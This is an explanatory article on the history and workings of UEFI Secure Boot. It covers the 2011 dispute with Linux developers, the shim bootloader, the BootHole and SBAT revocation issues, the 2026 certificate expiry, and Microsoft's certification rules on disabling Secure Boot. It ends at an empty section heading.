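# UEFI Secure Boot and the Windows 11 TPM requirement: how contested PC security hardware became standard

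## How Secure Boot works and why Linux developers objected in 2011

UEFI Secure Boot stops a PC from starting software unless a trusted key has signed it. It is part of the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), the standard for a PC's firmware, which is the built-in software that runs first when someone switches the machine on. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate component that guards keys and records what the computer started. In 2011 Microsoft announced that PCs certified for Windows 8 would have to ship with Secure Boot on, and ten years later Windows 11 required a TPM 2.0. The 2011 announcement alarmed developers of Linux, the free operating system that many people install on computers sold with Windows, because they feared that the new PCs would run only Windows. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) now describes Secure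 Boot as ubiquitous and normally on by default.

### What runs before the operating system

When a PC starts, its firmware sets up the processor, memory and attached devices, then runs a bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system. For decades PC firmware followed an older design, the BIOS, and ran whatever bootloader it found. That openness was useful to hobbyists and makers of add-on hardware, but also to malware writers.

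Matthew Garrett, the Red Hat engineer who warned about Secure Boot in 2011, described the threat it was meant to counter at a Linux security conference a year later. As Edge (2012) reported in *LSS*, Garrett said that Microsoft and others had made operating systems much harder to attack, so attackers were turning to the code that runs before the operating system loads. A "bootkit" replaces the first piece of code on the disk and can then alter the operating system as it loads. When an antivirus program tries to inspect the boot code, the bootkit returns a clean copy, so security software that starts after the bootkit cannot trust what it sees.

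Secure Boot is an answer to that problem. The NSA dates it to version 2.0 of the UEFI standard, in 2006. Randal (2011) dates it to version 2.3.1, of April 2011, which revised the feature and which Windows 8 relied on. Randal wrote in November 2011 to correct a rumour that Secure Boot had blocked an installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, on an HP machine. No hardware with the feature had shipped by then, so the argument that autumn was about future computers.

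### The check, step by step

A digital signature lets the firmware check who approved a program and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer has two related keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone may have. The UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, the chapter of the standard that defines the check, describes the procedure. The signer runs the program through a hashing algorithm, which produces a short value that changes if the file changes, then encrypts this hash with the private key and embeds the result in the file. The firmware later recomputes the hash, decrypts the embedded one with the public key, and compares the two.

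In practice the firmware mostly stores certificates, which tie a public key to a named holder. One certificate can vouch for others beneath it, so a single entry can cover everything a company signs. Four stores in the firmware determine whose signatures count:

| Store | Contents | Usual holder of the private key | Power of that key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate | The PC maker | Changes the key exchange keys, and the two lists below |
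| Key exchange keys (KEK) | One or more certificates | Microsoft, sometimes the PC maker as well | Changes the two lists below |
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes of software that may start | Microsoft for Windows, others for their own software | Signs software that will start |
| Revocation list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of software that must not start | Not applicable | None |

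The PC stores only public keys. *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance*, by Microsoft architects Manan and van der Hoeven, told PC makers to lock away the private half of the platform key after shipping, since they would probably never use it again. A maker could create one platform key for each PC, for each model or for everything it built. Using one key for everything is the simplest to manage, but a thief who obtains that key can compromise all of the maker's PCs.

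A PC with no platform key is in "setup mode", in which software can write to all four stores without proving its authority. Once a platform key is installed, changes to the key exchange keys must be signed with the platform key, and changes to the two lists must be signed with a key exchange key or the platform key. Whoever installs the platform key therefore controls who else can change the lists.

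For example, on a laptop certified for Windows 8, db holds Microsoft's 2011 certificate for Windows, without which Windows would not start, and dbx is nearly empty. The firmware finds the Windows bootloader on the disk and computes its hash. It first checks dbx, which contains neither the hash nor any certificate behind the signature. It then finds the Windows certificate in db, decodes the signature with that certificate's public key, and gets the same hash it computed. The bootloader runs and checks the next Windows component. If malware had altered the file, the hashes would differ and the firmware would stop there.

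Now the owner plugs in a USB stick carrying an unsigned Linux bootloader. The firmware computes the hash and again finds nothing in dbx. But the file has no signature to test against the certificates in db, and db does not list its hash either. The rule for software on neither list is refusal, so the firmware moves to its next boot option, which on this laptop is Windows. Nobody has judged the Linux bootloader dangerous. It fails because nobody with authority over db has approved it, and a signature from Red Hat's own key would not have helped, since this laptop has no Red Hat certificate. (The 2011 certificates reached their expiry dates between June and October 2026, and Microsoft has been rolling out replacements dated 2023. The check itself works as before.)

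### Windows certification as a lever

The UEFI standard describes Secure Boot but does not require its use, so a PC maker could have shipped it switched off or left it out. Microsoft changed that through Windows certification, the requirements a PC must meet to carry the Windows logo. CNX Software's *UEFI Secure Boot* traces the alarm to a single slide that Arie van der Hoeven showed at Microsoft's Build conference in September 2011, which listed Secure Boot as "Required for Windows 8 client".

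Windows 8 did not need Secure Boot to run. Garrett pointed out in a comment under *An update on UEFI secure boot* (Brockmeier, 2011) that it would start on an old BIOS machine. Only the Windows 8 logo required Secure Boot, but PC makers could hardly do without the logo, because Microsoft paid marketing money to companies that advertised certified machines. According to Edge, Garrett told his 2012 audience that the profit on a laptop was "pennies", so this money made a big difference. Garrett also estimated that Microsoft had well over 90% of the desktop market, which left PC makers few other customers to build for. Brockmeier's description of the requirement as "more or less mandatory" seems right.

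### Garrett's warning and Microsoft's reply

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had learned of the plan in early August and discussed it for some weeks with hardware and firmware companies. On 20 September Garrett published *UEFI secure booting* (2011), a blog post that began by discussing who would hold the keys. UEFI had no central signing authority. Each PC maker could sign the copies of Windows it installed, but then a boxed copy from a shop would not start. Garrett therefore expected Microsoft to sign Windows itself and have every PC maker install Microsoft's certificate. A computer with only Microsoft's and the PC maker's keys would not boot an ordinary copy of Linux.

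Garrett saw several obstacles to Linux distributors signing their own software. GRUB 2, a widely used Linux bootloader, was under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which Garrett read as requiring distributors to hand over their signing keys, and a key that everyone has provides no security. An older GRUB was under version 2 of the licence, which was less explicit, but Garrett thought that exploiting the grey area would show bad faith. Linux developers were also about to make the kernel, the core of the operating system, part of the bootloader. The kernel would then need a signature too, although Linux users routinely build their own kernels. A distributor that signed everything would still have to persuade every PC maker to install its certificate.

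The licence problem was the shortest-lived of these. Garrett and others later discussed it with the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, and concluded that distributors could keep their signing keys secret as long as users could install their own. The owner's access to the key stores therefore mattered legally as well as practically.

An option to turn Secure Boot off would avoid these problems, and Garrett had no indication that Microsoft would forbid one. But firmware companies and PC makers tended to supply only the minimum their market demanded, so almost certainly only some machines would have the option. Garrett thought it was "probably not worth panicking yet", though it was worth being concerned. The Register's *MS denies secure boot will exclude Linux* (2011) quoted a stronger warning from Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, that extending Microsoft's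 monopoly to hardware "would be a disaster".

Microsoft answered on 22 September with *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*, a post written by Tony Mangefeste of its Ecosystem team and introduced by Steven Sinofsky. The post began with the threat from malware that loads first, which can prevent antivirus software from loading at all. Most PCs of the time had no protection against it. Mangefeste gave no figures for how common such attacks were, but the weakness was real and Garrett never disputed it. Secure Boot came from the UEFI Forum rather than from Microsoft alone. Any company or individual could join this industry body for free, and Microsoft held one seat on its board.

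Mangefeste said certification required Secure Boot to be on by default, PC makers to block unauthorised firmware updates, and programs to be unable to turn Secure Boot off. Without the last rule, malware could disable it. He said PC makers were otherwise free to choose which certificates to install and how customers could manage them, and that Microsoft did not control the settings for any operating system but its own. As evidence, he showed the firmware menu of a Samsung tablet that Microsoft had given to developers at Build, which included an option to turn Secure Boot off. Customers who used the option did so at their own risk, he said, but "the customer is in control of their PC".

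Garrett replied the next day, "Microsoft's rebuttal is entirely factually accurate. But it's also misleading." The tablet showed that a maker could offer the switch, but the certification rules did not require it, and hardware companies had already told Red Hat that some machines would lack it. The rules also did not require any keys besides Microsoft's. Garrett argued that the customer was in control only if "customer" meant the hardware manufacturer. Microsoft could make PC makers include its certificate. No competitor could do the same, including Red Hat and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. Neither could makers of graphics cards such as Nvidia and AMD, whose cards carry start-up code that the firmware also checks. An owner who swapped graphics cards might therefore get no picture until the operating system loaded.

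A reader fairly objected in a comment under the post that certification did not forbid an off switch or other companies' keys either. PC makers, and so ultimately buyers, could choose, and a bank might well prefer computers that start only one system. Garrett's point about market power weakens this argument, because someone buying one laptop has little influence over what its maker puts in the firmware.

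PC makers' stated plans were more reassuring than the rules. OSNews reported that Dell planned to include the switch, and it also relayed a statement from HP that had little substance. The firmware company AMI would recommend a switch but leave the decision to PC makers. Mark Doran, president of the UEFI Forum, told Brockmeier that he could find nobody planning a system without one, apart from kiosks, because too many customers still needed older versions of Windows. By mid-October Garrett also expected most hardware to have the switch for that reason. But customers would not need those older versions forever, and none of these statements was binding.

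### An off switch or the keys

The Free Software Foundation, a charity that campaigns for software that users may study and change, made its case to the public that October in *Stand up for your freedom to install free software*. It accepted that Secure Boot could deserve its name if users could authorise the programs they wanted, but proposed calling it "Restricted Boot" if they could not. The statement asked PC makers either to let owners disable the restrictions or to give them a "sure-fire way" to install a free operating system. Signers promised not to buy or recommend machines that offered neither option. The foundation's *Signers* page (2011) counts more than 50,000 signers.

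Garrett thought an off switch was not enough. In *Management of UEFI secure booting*, published on 19 October 2011, he credited the foundation with identifying the underlying issue, which was whether "the end user [has] the ability to manage their own keys". Turning Secure Boot off would let Linux run, but Linux users would lose a useful protection, and they would first have to find the setting in menus that differed between manufacturers.

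Signing Linux would not have solved the problem either. Linux distributors could share one key, but there was no obvious trusted party to manage it. Each could lobby every PC maker separately, but then a computer might boot Red Hat's Linux but not Ubuntu. Or they could get their signatures through a company that PC makers already trusted, most plausibly Microsoft. Microsoft had given no sign that it would agree, though it later did, which led to the small signed bootloader called shim. All of these arrangements favoured companies, because a volunteer project or a person who had modified a kernel at home would have no trusted key.

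Garrett proposed a standard location for a key file on installation media. When someone booted from a USB stick or disc containing one, the firmware would ask whether to install the key. The UEFI standard already let firmware ask whether to run an unknown program, but Garrett had heard that Microsoft's rules would forbid this. Users would also have to approve the program again after every bootloader update, whereas they would only have to approve a key once. Restricting the prompt to removable media also meant that malware already on the hard disk could not trigger it. People might still approve a key from a malicious USB stick, but an attacker who could persuade them to do that could probably also persuade them to disable Secure Boot.

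Canonical and Red Hat made a similar case to PC makers in a white paper of 28 October, which Garrett wrote with Jeremy Kerr of Canonical and the kernel developer James Bottomley. Canonical's own summary, *White Paper* (Tuson Palau, 2011), says the two companies wanted owners to be able to edit the list of approved software, so that Windows and Linux could share a PC with Secure Boot on. They also wanted an easy way to turn Secure Boot on or off, for people who lacked the technical knowledge to manage keys. The foundation would have accepted either. The white paper also recommended that PCs ship in setup mode, with the first keys added when someone installed an operating system (Thomas-Krenn, *UEFI Secure Boot*).

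The Linux Foundation, an industry group, published its own paper that month. In *Making UEFI Secure Boot Work With Open Platforms*, Bottomley and Corbet (2011) argued that the owner should hold the platform key, and that this was the original intent of the UEFI standard. Windows could still install the PC maker's key at first start for owners who preferred to leave this to others, provided they could reset the machine later. The scheme is elegant but demanding for ordinary buyers, and a reader of Garrett's blog had already noticed a weakness in it, which is that a shop technician often answers the questions when a new PC first starts.

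Bottomley and Corbet also proposed a neutral authority to issue certificates to all hardware and software companies. A year later, nobody had volunteered to run one for Linux. Garrett estimated that it would cost at least millions of dollars and take more than a year to prepare.

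## How the shim bootloader starts Linux under a Microsoft signature

Shim is a small bootloader, signed by Microsoft, that checks and starts a Linux distribution's own software. Garrett and his colleagues at Red Hat developed it in 2012 for Fedora, the free distribution that Red Hat sponsors. The next version, Fedora 18, was due around the same time as Windows 8, so people would soon be trying to install it on PCs with Secure Boot turned on.

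### Fedora's three options

Fedora chose not to rely on telling people to turn Secure Boot off, although Microsoft had by then changed its rules so that certified PCs with x86 processors, the usual kind in desktops and laptops, had to let their owners do this. On Fedora's mailing list, Kevin Kofler asked why the project did not make it the first step of the instructions. Torcz (2012) replied that Fedora had to "just work", even for people who had never opened a firmware menu. Garrett gave the same reason in a post excerpted in Linux Today's *Implementing UEFI Secure Boot in Fedora*. In *Free Software Foundation recommendations for free operating system distributions considering Secure Boot*, Sullivan (2012) warned that makers of proprietary software could describe such an instruction as "disable security on your computer", which would mislead new users into thinking free software was unsafe.

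Another option was to ask every PC maker to install a Fedora key beside Microsoft's. Peter Jones (2012), who worked on Fedora's Secure Boot support with Garrett, thought this would be very hard to justify to other Linux developers. A new distribution would have to spend years building relationships with every hardware company, and those companies would not talk to it until it had a large following. It could hardly gain one while its software would not start. Firmware storage was also scarce, so makers would probably have added keys slowly and unevenly. Garrett also worried that Fedora's signing keys, which mattered only to people who had chosen Fedora, would become a much more attractive target if every x86 PC trusted them.

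The remaining option was Microsoft, which offered to sign other companies' boot software under a certificate separate from the one for Windows. That certificate, formally Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011, is called the third-party certificate here. Access cost $99. According to Linux Magazine's *Red Hat Will Address Secure Boot Issue in Fedora 18*, the money went to Verisign, which checked applicants' identities, and a single payment covered any number of files. Garrett argued that this route worked on the widest range of hardware and gave Fedora no privilege over other distributions.

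Garrett described the procedure that October. The applicant bought an identity certificate from Verisign, used it to open an account on Microsoft's hardware developer site, agreed to the contracts and uploaded a file. Microsoft returned a signed copy, usually about a day later. Because the signature sits at the end of the file, the applicant could easily confirm that Microsoft had changed nothing else. Linux developers have since added a review by a team of volunteers, who check each distribution's shim before Microsoft signs it.

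### From the firmware to the kernel's modules

Fedora could not get Microsoft to sign GRUB, its usual bootloader, because Microsoft refuses to sign software under the GNU General Public License, for reasons that Garrett considers unreasonable. Fedora also updated GRUB and the kernel often, and did not want to wait for Microsoft each time. Shim, a separate program that should rarely change, solved both problems. It contains a public key, and Fedora holds the matching private key.

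Fedora's feature plan, by Jones and Garrett, sets out the sequence. Each program checks the next one before handing over control:

| Program in control | What it checks | Key that verifies the signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | Shim | Microsoft's third-party certificate, in the firmware's allowed list |
| Shim | GRUB | Fedora's key, built into shim |
| GRUB | The Linux kernel | Fedora's key |
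| Kernel | Modules, such as device drivers, that it loads while running | A key the kernel trusts, normally Fedora's |

When Fedora fixes a kernel bug, it can sign the new kernel with its own private key and send it to users the same day. Shim and GRUB don't change, and the key inside shim still matches, so the computer starts the new kernel without Microsoft's involvement. Only a change to shim itself requires a new signature from Microsoft. Garrett hoped in 2012 that this would never be necessary, but he has since admitted he was wrong.

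### Why the kernel needed restrictions

Signing the kernel would achieve little if that kernel could then start any code. The Linux function kexec replaces the running kernel with another one without going back through the firmware, so Secure Boot does not check the new kernel. Garrett told his 2012 conference audience that an attacker could start a properly signed Linux and then use kexec to launch a tampered Windows, as Edge reported. The owner would see Windows start as usual. Microsoft would respond by blacklisting the Linux bootloader, and Garrett said "our management was not enthusiastic" about that prospect.

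With Secure Boot on, Fedora's kernel therefore does not load unsigned modules or use kexec to start an unsigned kernel. Fedora's *What is Secure boot?* also lists restrictions on direct access to physical memory and on hibernation, which saves the contents of memory to disk and reloads them later. A doctored hibernation file could put unapproved code straight into memory. These rules apply even to root, the administrator account that can normally do anything on a Linux machine, and only someone physically at the computer can lift them.

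One reader of Edge's report used hibernation regularly and threatened to leave if Red Hat disabled it "to appease Microsoft". Anyone who built their own kernel now had to sign it or turn off the checks. Ubuntu did not require signed modules. When a reader of Garrett's blog asked why Microsoft would not revoke Ubuntu's shim for this, Jones answered that Microsoft would, "but not until it's actually used that way".

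### Keys that the owner adds

Owners who wanted to sign their own software could already add a key through the firmware's menus. Developers at SUSE, another company that sells Linux, designed an easier way, in which shim keeps a second list of trusted keys, called Machine Owner Keys, in a part of the firmware's storage that only boot software can change.

To add a key, the owner makes a request from within Linux and chooses a password. At the next restart, shim finds the request and shows a prompt. If nobody responds, the computer starts as usual without adding the key. If the owner chooses to enrol the key and enters the password again, shim adds the key to its list. Malware that has taken over Linux can also make a request, but someone at the keyboard must approve it during the restart. The owner can turn off shim's own checking with a similar request, which requires entering three randomly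 chosen characters of the password. The firmware still checks shim and Windows.

Shim also gained a key prompt similar to the one Garrett had proposed in 2011, without any help from PC makers. LWN's *Garrett* (2012) reported that he had merged SUSE's code into shim with one significant change. SUSE's version refused to start a bootloader signed with an unknown key, but Garrett's displayed a menu from which the user could find the right key on the installation disc and approve it. Garrett's *Further UEFI bootloader work* (2012) describes an added option to approve the hash of a particular file, so a distribution did not have to sign anything of its own.

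Garrett released a signed copy of shim on 30 November 2012, at the end of his last day at Red Hat, according to Softpedia's *All Linux Distributions Get the Secure Boot Bootloader*. A small distribution could put this copy on its installation disc along with its own key. It did not have to pay $99, open a Microsoft account or get Garrett's permission, but its users had to go through an unfamiliar menu once. Garrett reported in February 2013 that Ubuntu, Fedora and several smaller distributions were using shim. The Linux Foundation had just released its own signed bootloader, but Garrett thought most distributions would probably prefer shim.

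### The argument over relying on Microsoft

The Free Software Foundation had published its white paper, written by Sullivan, that June, before most of this work was finished. The foundation liked much of Fedora's thinking and agreed that the plan complied with the GPLv3. It was more critical of Canonical, which planned to drop GRUB 2 from Ubuntu on Secure Boot machines because it feared the licence would force it to reveal its private key. Sullivan called this fear unfounded, since any such duty would fall on the company that sold a locked computer. Canonical later decided to use GRUB 2.

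Sullivan objected mainly that people would have to trust Microsoft in order to start an official copy of Fedora. The signing format of the time allowed only one signature per file, so an owner who removed Microsoft's certificate could no longer start Fedora's shim with Secure Boot on. He also rejected Fedora's suggestion that other developers join Microsoft's programme. The $99 fee was a lot of money for many people, and applicants had to provide notarised identification, sign about half a dozen contracts and agree to receive targeted advertisements. Sullivan wanted distributions to help users create and install their own keys. If the only alternative was to trust companies hostile to free software, he wrote, "we better just turn Secure Boot off".

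Red Hat replied to such criticism that few people would bother with a security feature if they had to collect and install keys by hand. Those who wanted to could still register their own keys for free, or disable the feature. Red Hat dismissed some critics as "conspiracy theorists" and called Microsoft's scheme "a good-faith initiative". In August 2012, however, Garrett acknowledged that trusting any third party risks running code the machine's owner does not want, and pointed out that owners of x86 PCs could delete every preinstalled key, including Microsoft's.

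The November release answered much of the complaint about Microsoft's programme, because small distributors no longer had to join it. But Microsoft remained the gatekeeper, as the foundation had predicted. *Enabling UEFI Secure Boot Across Modern Build Systems* (Vasquez, 2025) describes a "structural dependency on Microsoft's signing process" among the major distributions. A few distributions, including Arch and Gentoo, have users install their own keys, but Vasquez considers this impractical for the general public, and Red Hat was right about what most people would put up with.

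### BootHole and the cost of shared trust

Almost every PC trusts the third-party certificate, so a flaw in one company's signed software can endanger computers that have never run it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, predicted in 2012 that clever attackers would "take advantage of security bugs in signed software" and would not need a key.

In July 2020 the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a bug in GRUB 2, which nearly every distribution used, and named it BootHole. The flaw was in how GRUB read its settings file, and it let an attacker who already had administrator access run unapproved code before the operating system loaded. A signed shim would start any GRUB that its distributor had signed, including the flawed versions, so an attacker could copy an old shim and an old GRUB onto a PC that had only ever run Windows and exploit the bug there.

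The remedy was to revoke the old shims, which meant adding about 150 hashes and three certificates to the revocation list. These entries took up roughly a third of the space PCs typically have for the list, so a few more revocations on this scale would have filled it.

Developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes software by version. Shim and GRUB now each carry a generation number, which developers raise when they fix a serious flaw. The computer stores the lowest number allowed, and shim won't load anything below it. One short entry can block all older copies of GRUB, whoever built them, without replacing shim.

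In August 2024 a Windows update raised the SBAT minimum on some computers that also had Linux installed, and their older copies of Linux stopped starting. Microsoft had meant to exclude such machines. SBAT also cannot block a shim that predates it, because that shim doesn't check the stored number. These older shims have to be added to the revocation list one by one, so someone has to keep track of them. In July 2026 ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 Microsoft-signed shims with flaws about a decade old. *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they could bypass Secure Boot on almost any machine, and *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws to gain access* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that they had been revoked.

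### The 2026 certificate expiry

The 2011 certificates expired on three different dates:

| 2011 certificate | What it approves | Expiry in 2026 | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key exchange key | Changes to the allowed and revocation lists | 24 June | A 2023 key exchange key |
| Third-party certificate | Shim, other non-Windows boot software, start-up code on graphics and network cards | 27 June | Two 2023 certificates, one for the code on cards and one for everything else |
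| Windows certificate | The Windows bootloader | 19 October | A 2023 Windows certificate |

Unlike browsers, the standard firmware code ignores certificate expiry dates, so an expired certificate does not stop a PC from starting. Garrett explained the reason in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you* (2025). Firmware has no trustworthy source for the date. If it enforced expiry dates, a wrong clock could make it reject the graphics card's start-up code, and the owner would then have no picture with which to correct the clock. Garrett also pointed out that Microsoft had signed Fedora's shim through an intermediate certificate that expired in 2024, and computers using that shim were still starting.

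Microsoft cannot sign anything new with the old certificates once they expire. A PC that trusts only the 2011 set will still start its current software, but it will reject a future shim, Windows bootloader or graphics card that carries only a 2023 signature. Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that such machines no longer receive security fixes for the software that starts them. The reverse problem had appeared before June. Some new PCs trust only the 2023 certificates and so refuse older copies of Linux, according to the Debian Wiki (2026).

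Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 but did not begin signing shims with the new third-party one until October 2025. In May 2026 Steve McIntyre, a Debian developer on the team that reviews shims, warned other distributions that they had five weeks left to get a shim that would start on both old and new PCs. Microsoft was returning two copies of each shim, one signed with the old certificate and one with the new, and a distributor could combine both signatures in a single file. McIntyre recommended putting the older signature first, in case some old firmware read only one. The single-signature limit that Sullivan complained about in 2012 no longer applied, but both signatures on these shims were Microsoft's.

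Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* dates the company's doubly signed shim to 10 June. AlmaLinux, a free distribution, also had one in place, as Lukoshko explained in *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired*. McIntyre's team approved 21 shims between May and the certificate's expiry. In *It's dead, Jim!* (2026), he wrote that the expiry did not seem to have caused a disaster.

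Reports from the following months describe no wave of failures. Maldonado found machines without the new certificates still starting five days after the Windows certificate expired, and Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) reported the same at the end of October. The failures on record came from installing the new certificates. Red Hat warns that HP and Fujitsu block some certificate updates until the owner updates the firmware, because some machines had failed to start after the certificates were updated. Richard Hughes, who runs a firmware update service for Linux users, put the success rate in 2025 at about 98% for new key exchange keys and 99% for the allowed list, as Edge reported in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* (2025). With millions of PCs to update, even a 1% failure rate means many failed updates. Hughes also knew of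 at least one manufacturer that had lost the private half of its platform key, which it needed to approve the new key exchange key.

When someone finds the next serious flaw in shim, Microsoft can sign the repaired version only with the 2023 certificate. Owners of PCs that never received that certificate will have to keep the flawed shim or turn Secure Boot off.

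## Who may switch Secure Boot off, from 2012 to now

Most PC owners can turn Secure Boot off because Microsoft once required PC makers to let them. In December 2011, three months after Mangefeste said customers were in control of their PCs, Microsoft published certification rules for Windows 8 that required an off switch on x86 PCs. The same rules banned the switch on devices with ARM processors, the kind used in phones and most tablets. By mid-January, the journalist Glyn Moody had found the ban on page 116 of the rules.

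### The Windows 8 rules

Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems* required that a user physically at an x86 PC be able to turn Secure Boot off in the firmware menus, without the PC maker's private key. The menus also had to include a "Custom Mode", in which the user could change the platform key and the lists of allowed and revoked software. A maker could meet the Custom Mode requirement just by letting the user clear every key, which put the PC into setup mode, ready for new ones. The PC also had to have a way to restore the factory keys.

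| Rule for Windows 8 | x86 PC | ARM device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure Boot on when shipped | Required | Required |
| Owner can turn it off in the firmware menus | Required | Forbidden |
| Owner can change the keys | Required | Forbidden |
| Software can turn it off | Forbidden | Forbidden |

On x86 this was more than the Free Software Foundation had asked for, but Garrett did not get everything he wanted. As he had heard, the rules forbade firmware from offering to run a program that had failed the check, so the owner had to turn Secure Boot off before running it.

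Replacing the keys was also harder than the rules implied. Garrett explained in August 2012 that an owner who deleted Microsoft's keys would also block the start-up code on a plug-in graphics card, because Microsoft had signed it. The owner could add the hash of that code to the allowed list instead, and Fedora planned a tool to automate this. But a new card or a firmware update would bring the problem back, and Garrett had no good solution for that.

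Microsoft further restricted the many ARM devices that supported connected standby, a sleep mode in which a device stays online as a phone does. Their allowed list could hold only the Windows certificate, which ruled out shim. Among Microsoft's own tablets, the Surface Pro had an x86 processor and came under the PC rules, while the ARM-based Surface RT was locked to Windows.

### Why ARM was different

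Microsoft did not explain the difference. When Kurt Mackie asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to the September blog post (Mackie, 2012, *Windows 8 'Secure Boot' Issue Could Apply Only to ARM Hardware*). That post mentioned only "PCs". The certification document gives a "business justification" for many of its rules, such as keeping the fan off during connected standby (users might hear it and think the computer had a bug), but gives none for its Secure Boot rules.

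In *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices* (Williamson, 2012), the Software Freedom Law Center, which provides legal help to free software projects, suggested three reasons why Microsoft locked ARM devices but not x86 PCs. First, Microsoft had different hardware partners on ARM. Intel dominated the PC business and was a founding member of the UEFI Forum, whose recommendations the x86 rules closely followed. Second, Microsoft had no older versions of Windows to support on ARM, whereas locking x86 PCs would have angered customers who preferred Windows XP or Windows 7. Third, Microsoft dominated PC operating systems but had very little of the mobile market, so regulators were less likely to object to locked tablets.

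The point about older Windows has the best support, because PC makers had given the same reason in 2011 for keeping the switch. The antitrust explanation is also plausible, since the European Commission cited the switch soon afterwards when it found no reason to act against Microsoft. The case for Intel's influence is weaker, because Williamson's only evidence is that Microsoft's x86 rules resemble the forum's advice.

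Mangefeste's stated philosophy that customers should make decisions themselves cannot explain a rule that stopped them from doing so. Security concerns might explain it, but Williamson pointed out that Microsoft required Custom Mode on every x86 PC, which would be "a perverse demand" if the mode were a security threat. Microsoft could still have thought the controls risky everywhere and tolerated them on x86 for the sake of older versions of Windows, though if so, it never told the public.

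### The campaign against Restricted Boot

Locked phones and tablets were common long before Windows 8, and many ran Linux. In March 2013 Garrett argued that campaigners should target Restricted Boot, which owners cannot disable or set up with their own keys, instead of Secure Boot on PCs. In a post excerpted by LWN, he wrote, "We should have been campaigning against Restricted Boot 10 years ago." The traditional PC was losing importance, and he feared that free software would end up limited to enthusiasts who chose from a small set of suitable devices.

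The Free Software Foundation was closer to this position than it appeared from the argument. In a December 2012 statement carried by Slashdot's *FSF Does Want Secure Boot; They Just Want It Under User Control*, it said it wanted manufacturers to implement Secure Boot, as long as people could still install a fully free operating system, and acknowledged that many already did this.

Garrett's readers were less confident about PCs. One worried that makers would neglect the menus for managing keys, since they could tell customers who complained to use software that Microsoft had signed. Garrett replied that every machine he had tested worked properly, and that Microsoft had been very responsive about problems in pre-production hardware. Another reader observed that Microsoft required the controls only "for now", and argued that Linux distributors would hardly notice if the requirement went away,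 because they had accepted Microsoft's signature. Later events supported this objection more than the first.

### The Hispalinux complaint

That same week Hispalinux, a Spanish association of Linux users, filed a complaint against Microsoft with the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Hispalinux argued that Secure Boot made Linux difficult to start and harmed Europe's software industry. Redmond Channel Partner (2013) noted that the Commission had fined Microsoft $728 million earlier that month for failing to offer Windows 7 users a choice of browser.

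But the Commission had already given a preliminary view of Secure Boot. Joaquín Almunia, its competition commissioner, told the European Parliament in January that it had no evidence of a violation. He singled out one reason, that PC makers "can decide to give the end users the option to disable" Secure Boot (Almunia, 2013, *Joint answer given by Mr Almunia on behalf of the Commission*). This understated the x86 rule, which required PC makers to offer that option, and ignored ARM, where they could not offer it.

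Silicon UK's *Linux Users In Spain File An Official Complaint Against Microsoft* quoted Microsoft spokesman Robin Koch as saying the company was confident that its approach "complies with the law and helps keep customers safe". Garrett doubted the complaint's factual basis, writing in a comment under *Linux users file EU complaint against Microsoft (Reuters)* (2013) that he had yet to see a credible report of anyone unable to disable Secure Boot. He added that many people who blamed Secure Boot were trying to start old versions of Linux that handled UEFI badly.

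Microsoft filed a formal response in early 2014, and Hispalinux filed a rebuttal. The case then stalled, and Hispalinux's spokesman, Paul Brown, said they had "hit a stone wall", according to ID.nl's *Fresh antitrust complaint about Windows Secure Boot*. In 2015 the Commission told the Dutch magazine PCM that it was still assessing the complaint and had no date for a conclusion. It does not appear to have announced a decision since.

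### Windows 10 and an optional switch

A slide shown in March 2015 at WinHEC, Microsoft's hardware conference, had revived interest in the complaint. According to the slide, PCs for Windows 10 still had to ship with Secure Boot on, but the maker could decide "whether to allow [the] end user to turn off Secure Boot". Neowin asked Microsoft about the slide for its article *Windows 10 to lock out Linux with non-disableable Secure Boot* (2015). Microsoft replied with a list of its announcements at the conference and said it had nothing further to share.

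Neowin's headline overstated the change, because shim let the main Linux distributions start with Secure Boot on. The change mattered more to people who used an unsigned system or did not want to depend on Microsoft's signature. Hispalinux said the change confirmed "to the letter" its prediction that Windows 8 was a first step towards locking down PCs in general. The Free Software Foundation Europe had warned in 2012 that Microsoft could alter the requirements at any time. Both were right that the guarantee would not last. But the change probably did little for the antitrust case, because Almunia's answer had relied only on PC makers being able to choose to offer the switch, and they still could.

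The certification rules that followed kept more of the old guarantee than the slide implied. Peachy (2020), in a post to a Fedora-hosted mailing list, quoted the rules for Windows 10 version 2004, released in 2020. They still required an off switch and Custom Mode, but made both optional for devices "designed to always boot with a specific secure boot configuration". The document did not define such a device. Peachy thought the exception appeared to cover only ARM. On that reading, x86 makers still had to provide both controls, while ARM makers, who had been banned from providing them, could now choose. But the wording could also cover an x86 PC designed that way.

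Microsoft has issued several editions since, so the exception may have changed. Its *Windows Hardware Compatibility Program Specifications and Policies* lists the newest edition as the one for Windows 11 versions 25H2 and 26H1. In its online guidance, Microsoft tells PC makers to lock the firmware against changes, except for properly signed updates and changes by "a physically present user who is using firmware menus". The guidance allows for control by the owner but does not tell makers to provide a way to turn Secure Boot off.

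There is little sign that makers of mainstream x86 PCs have used whatever freedom they have to leave out the switch. Peachy was replying to Neal Gompa, who had heard from friends that some big companies' laptops lacked both controls. Gompa named no models and said he did not know for sure, and no confirmed case has become widely known. A maker would save very little by leaving out the switch and would lose the customers who need it.

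### The 2022 default on Secured-core PCs

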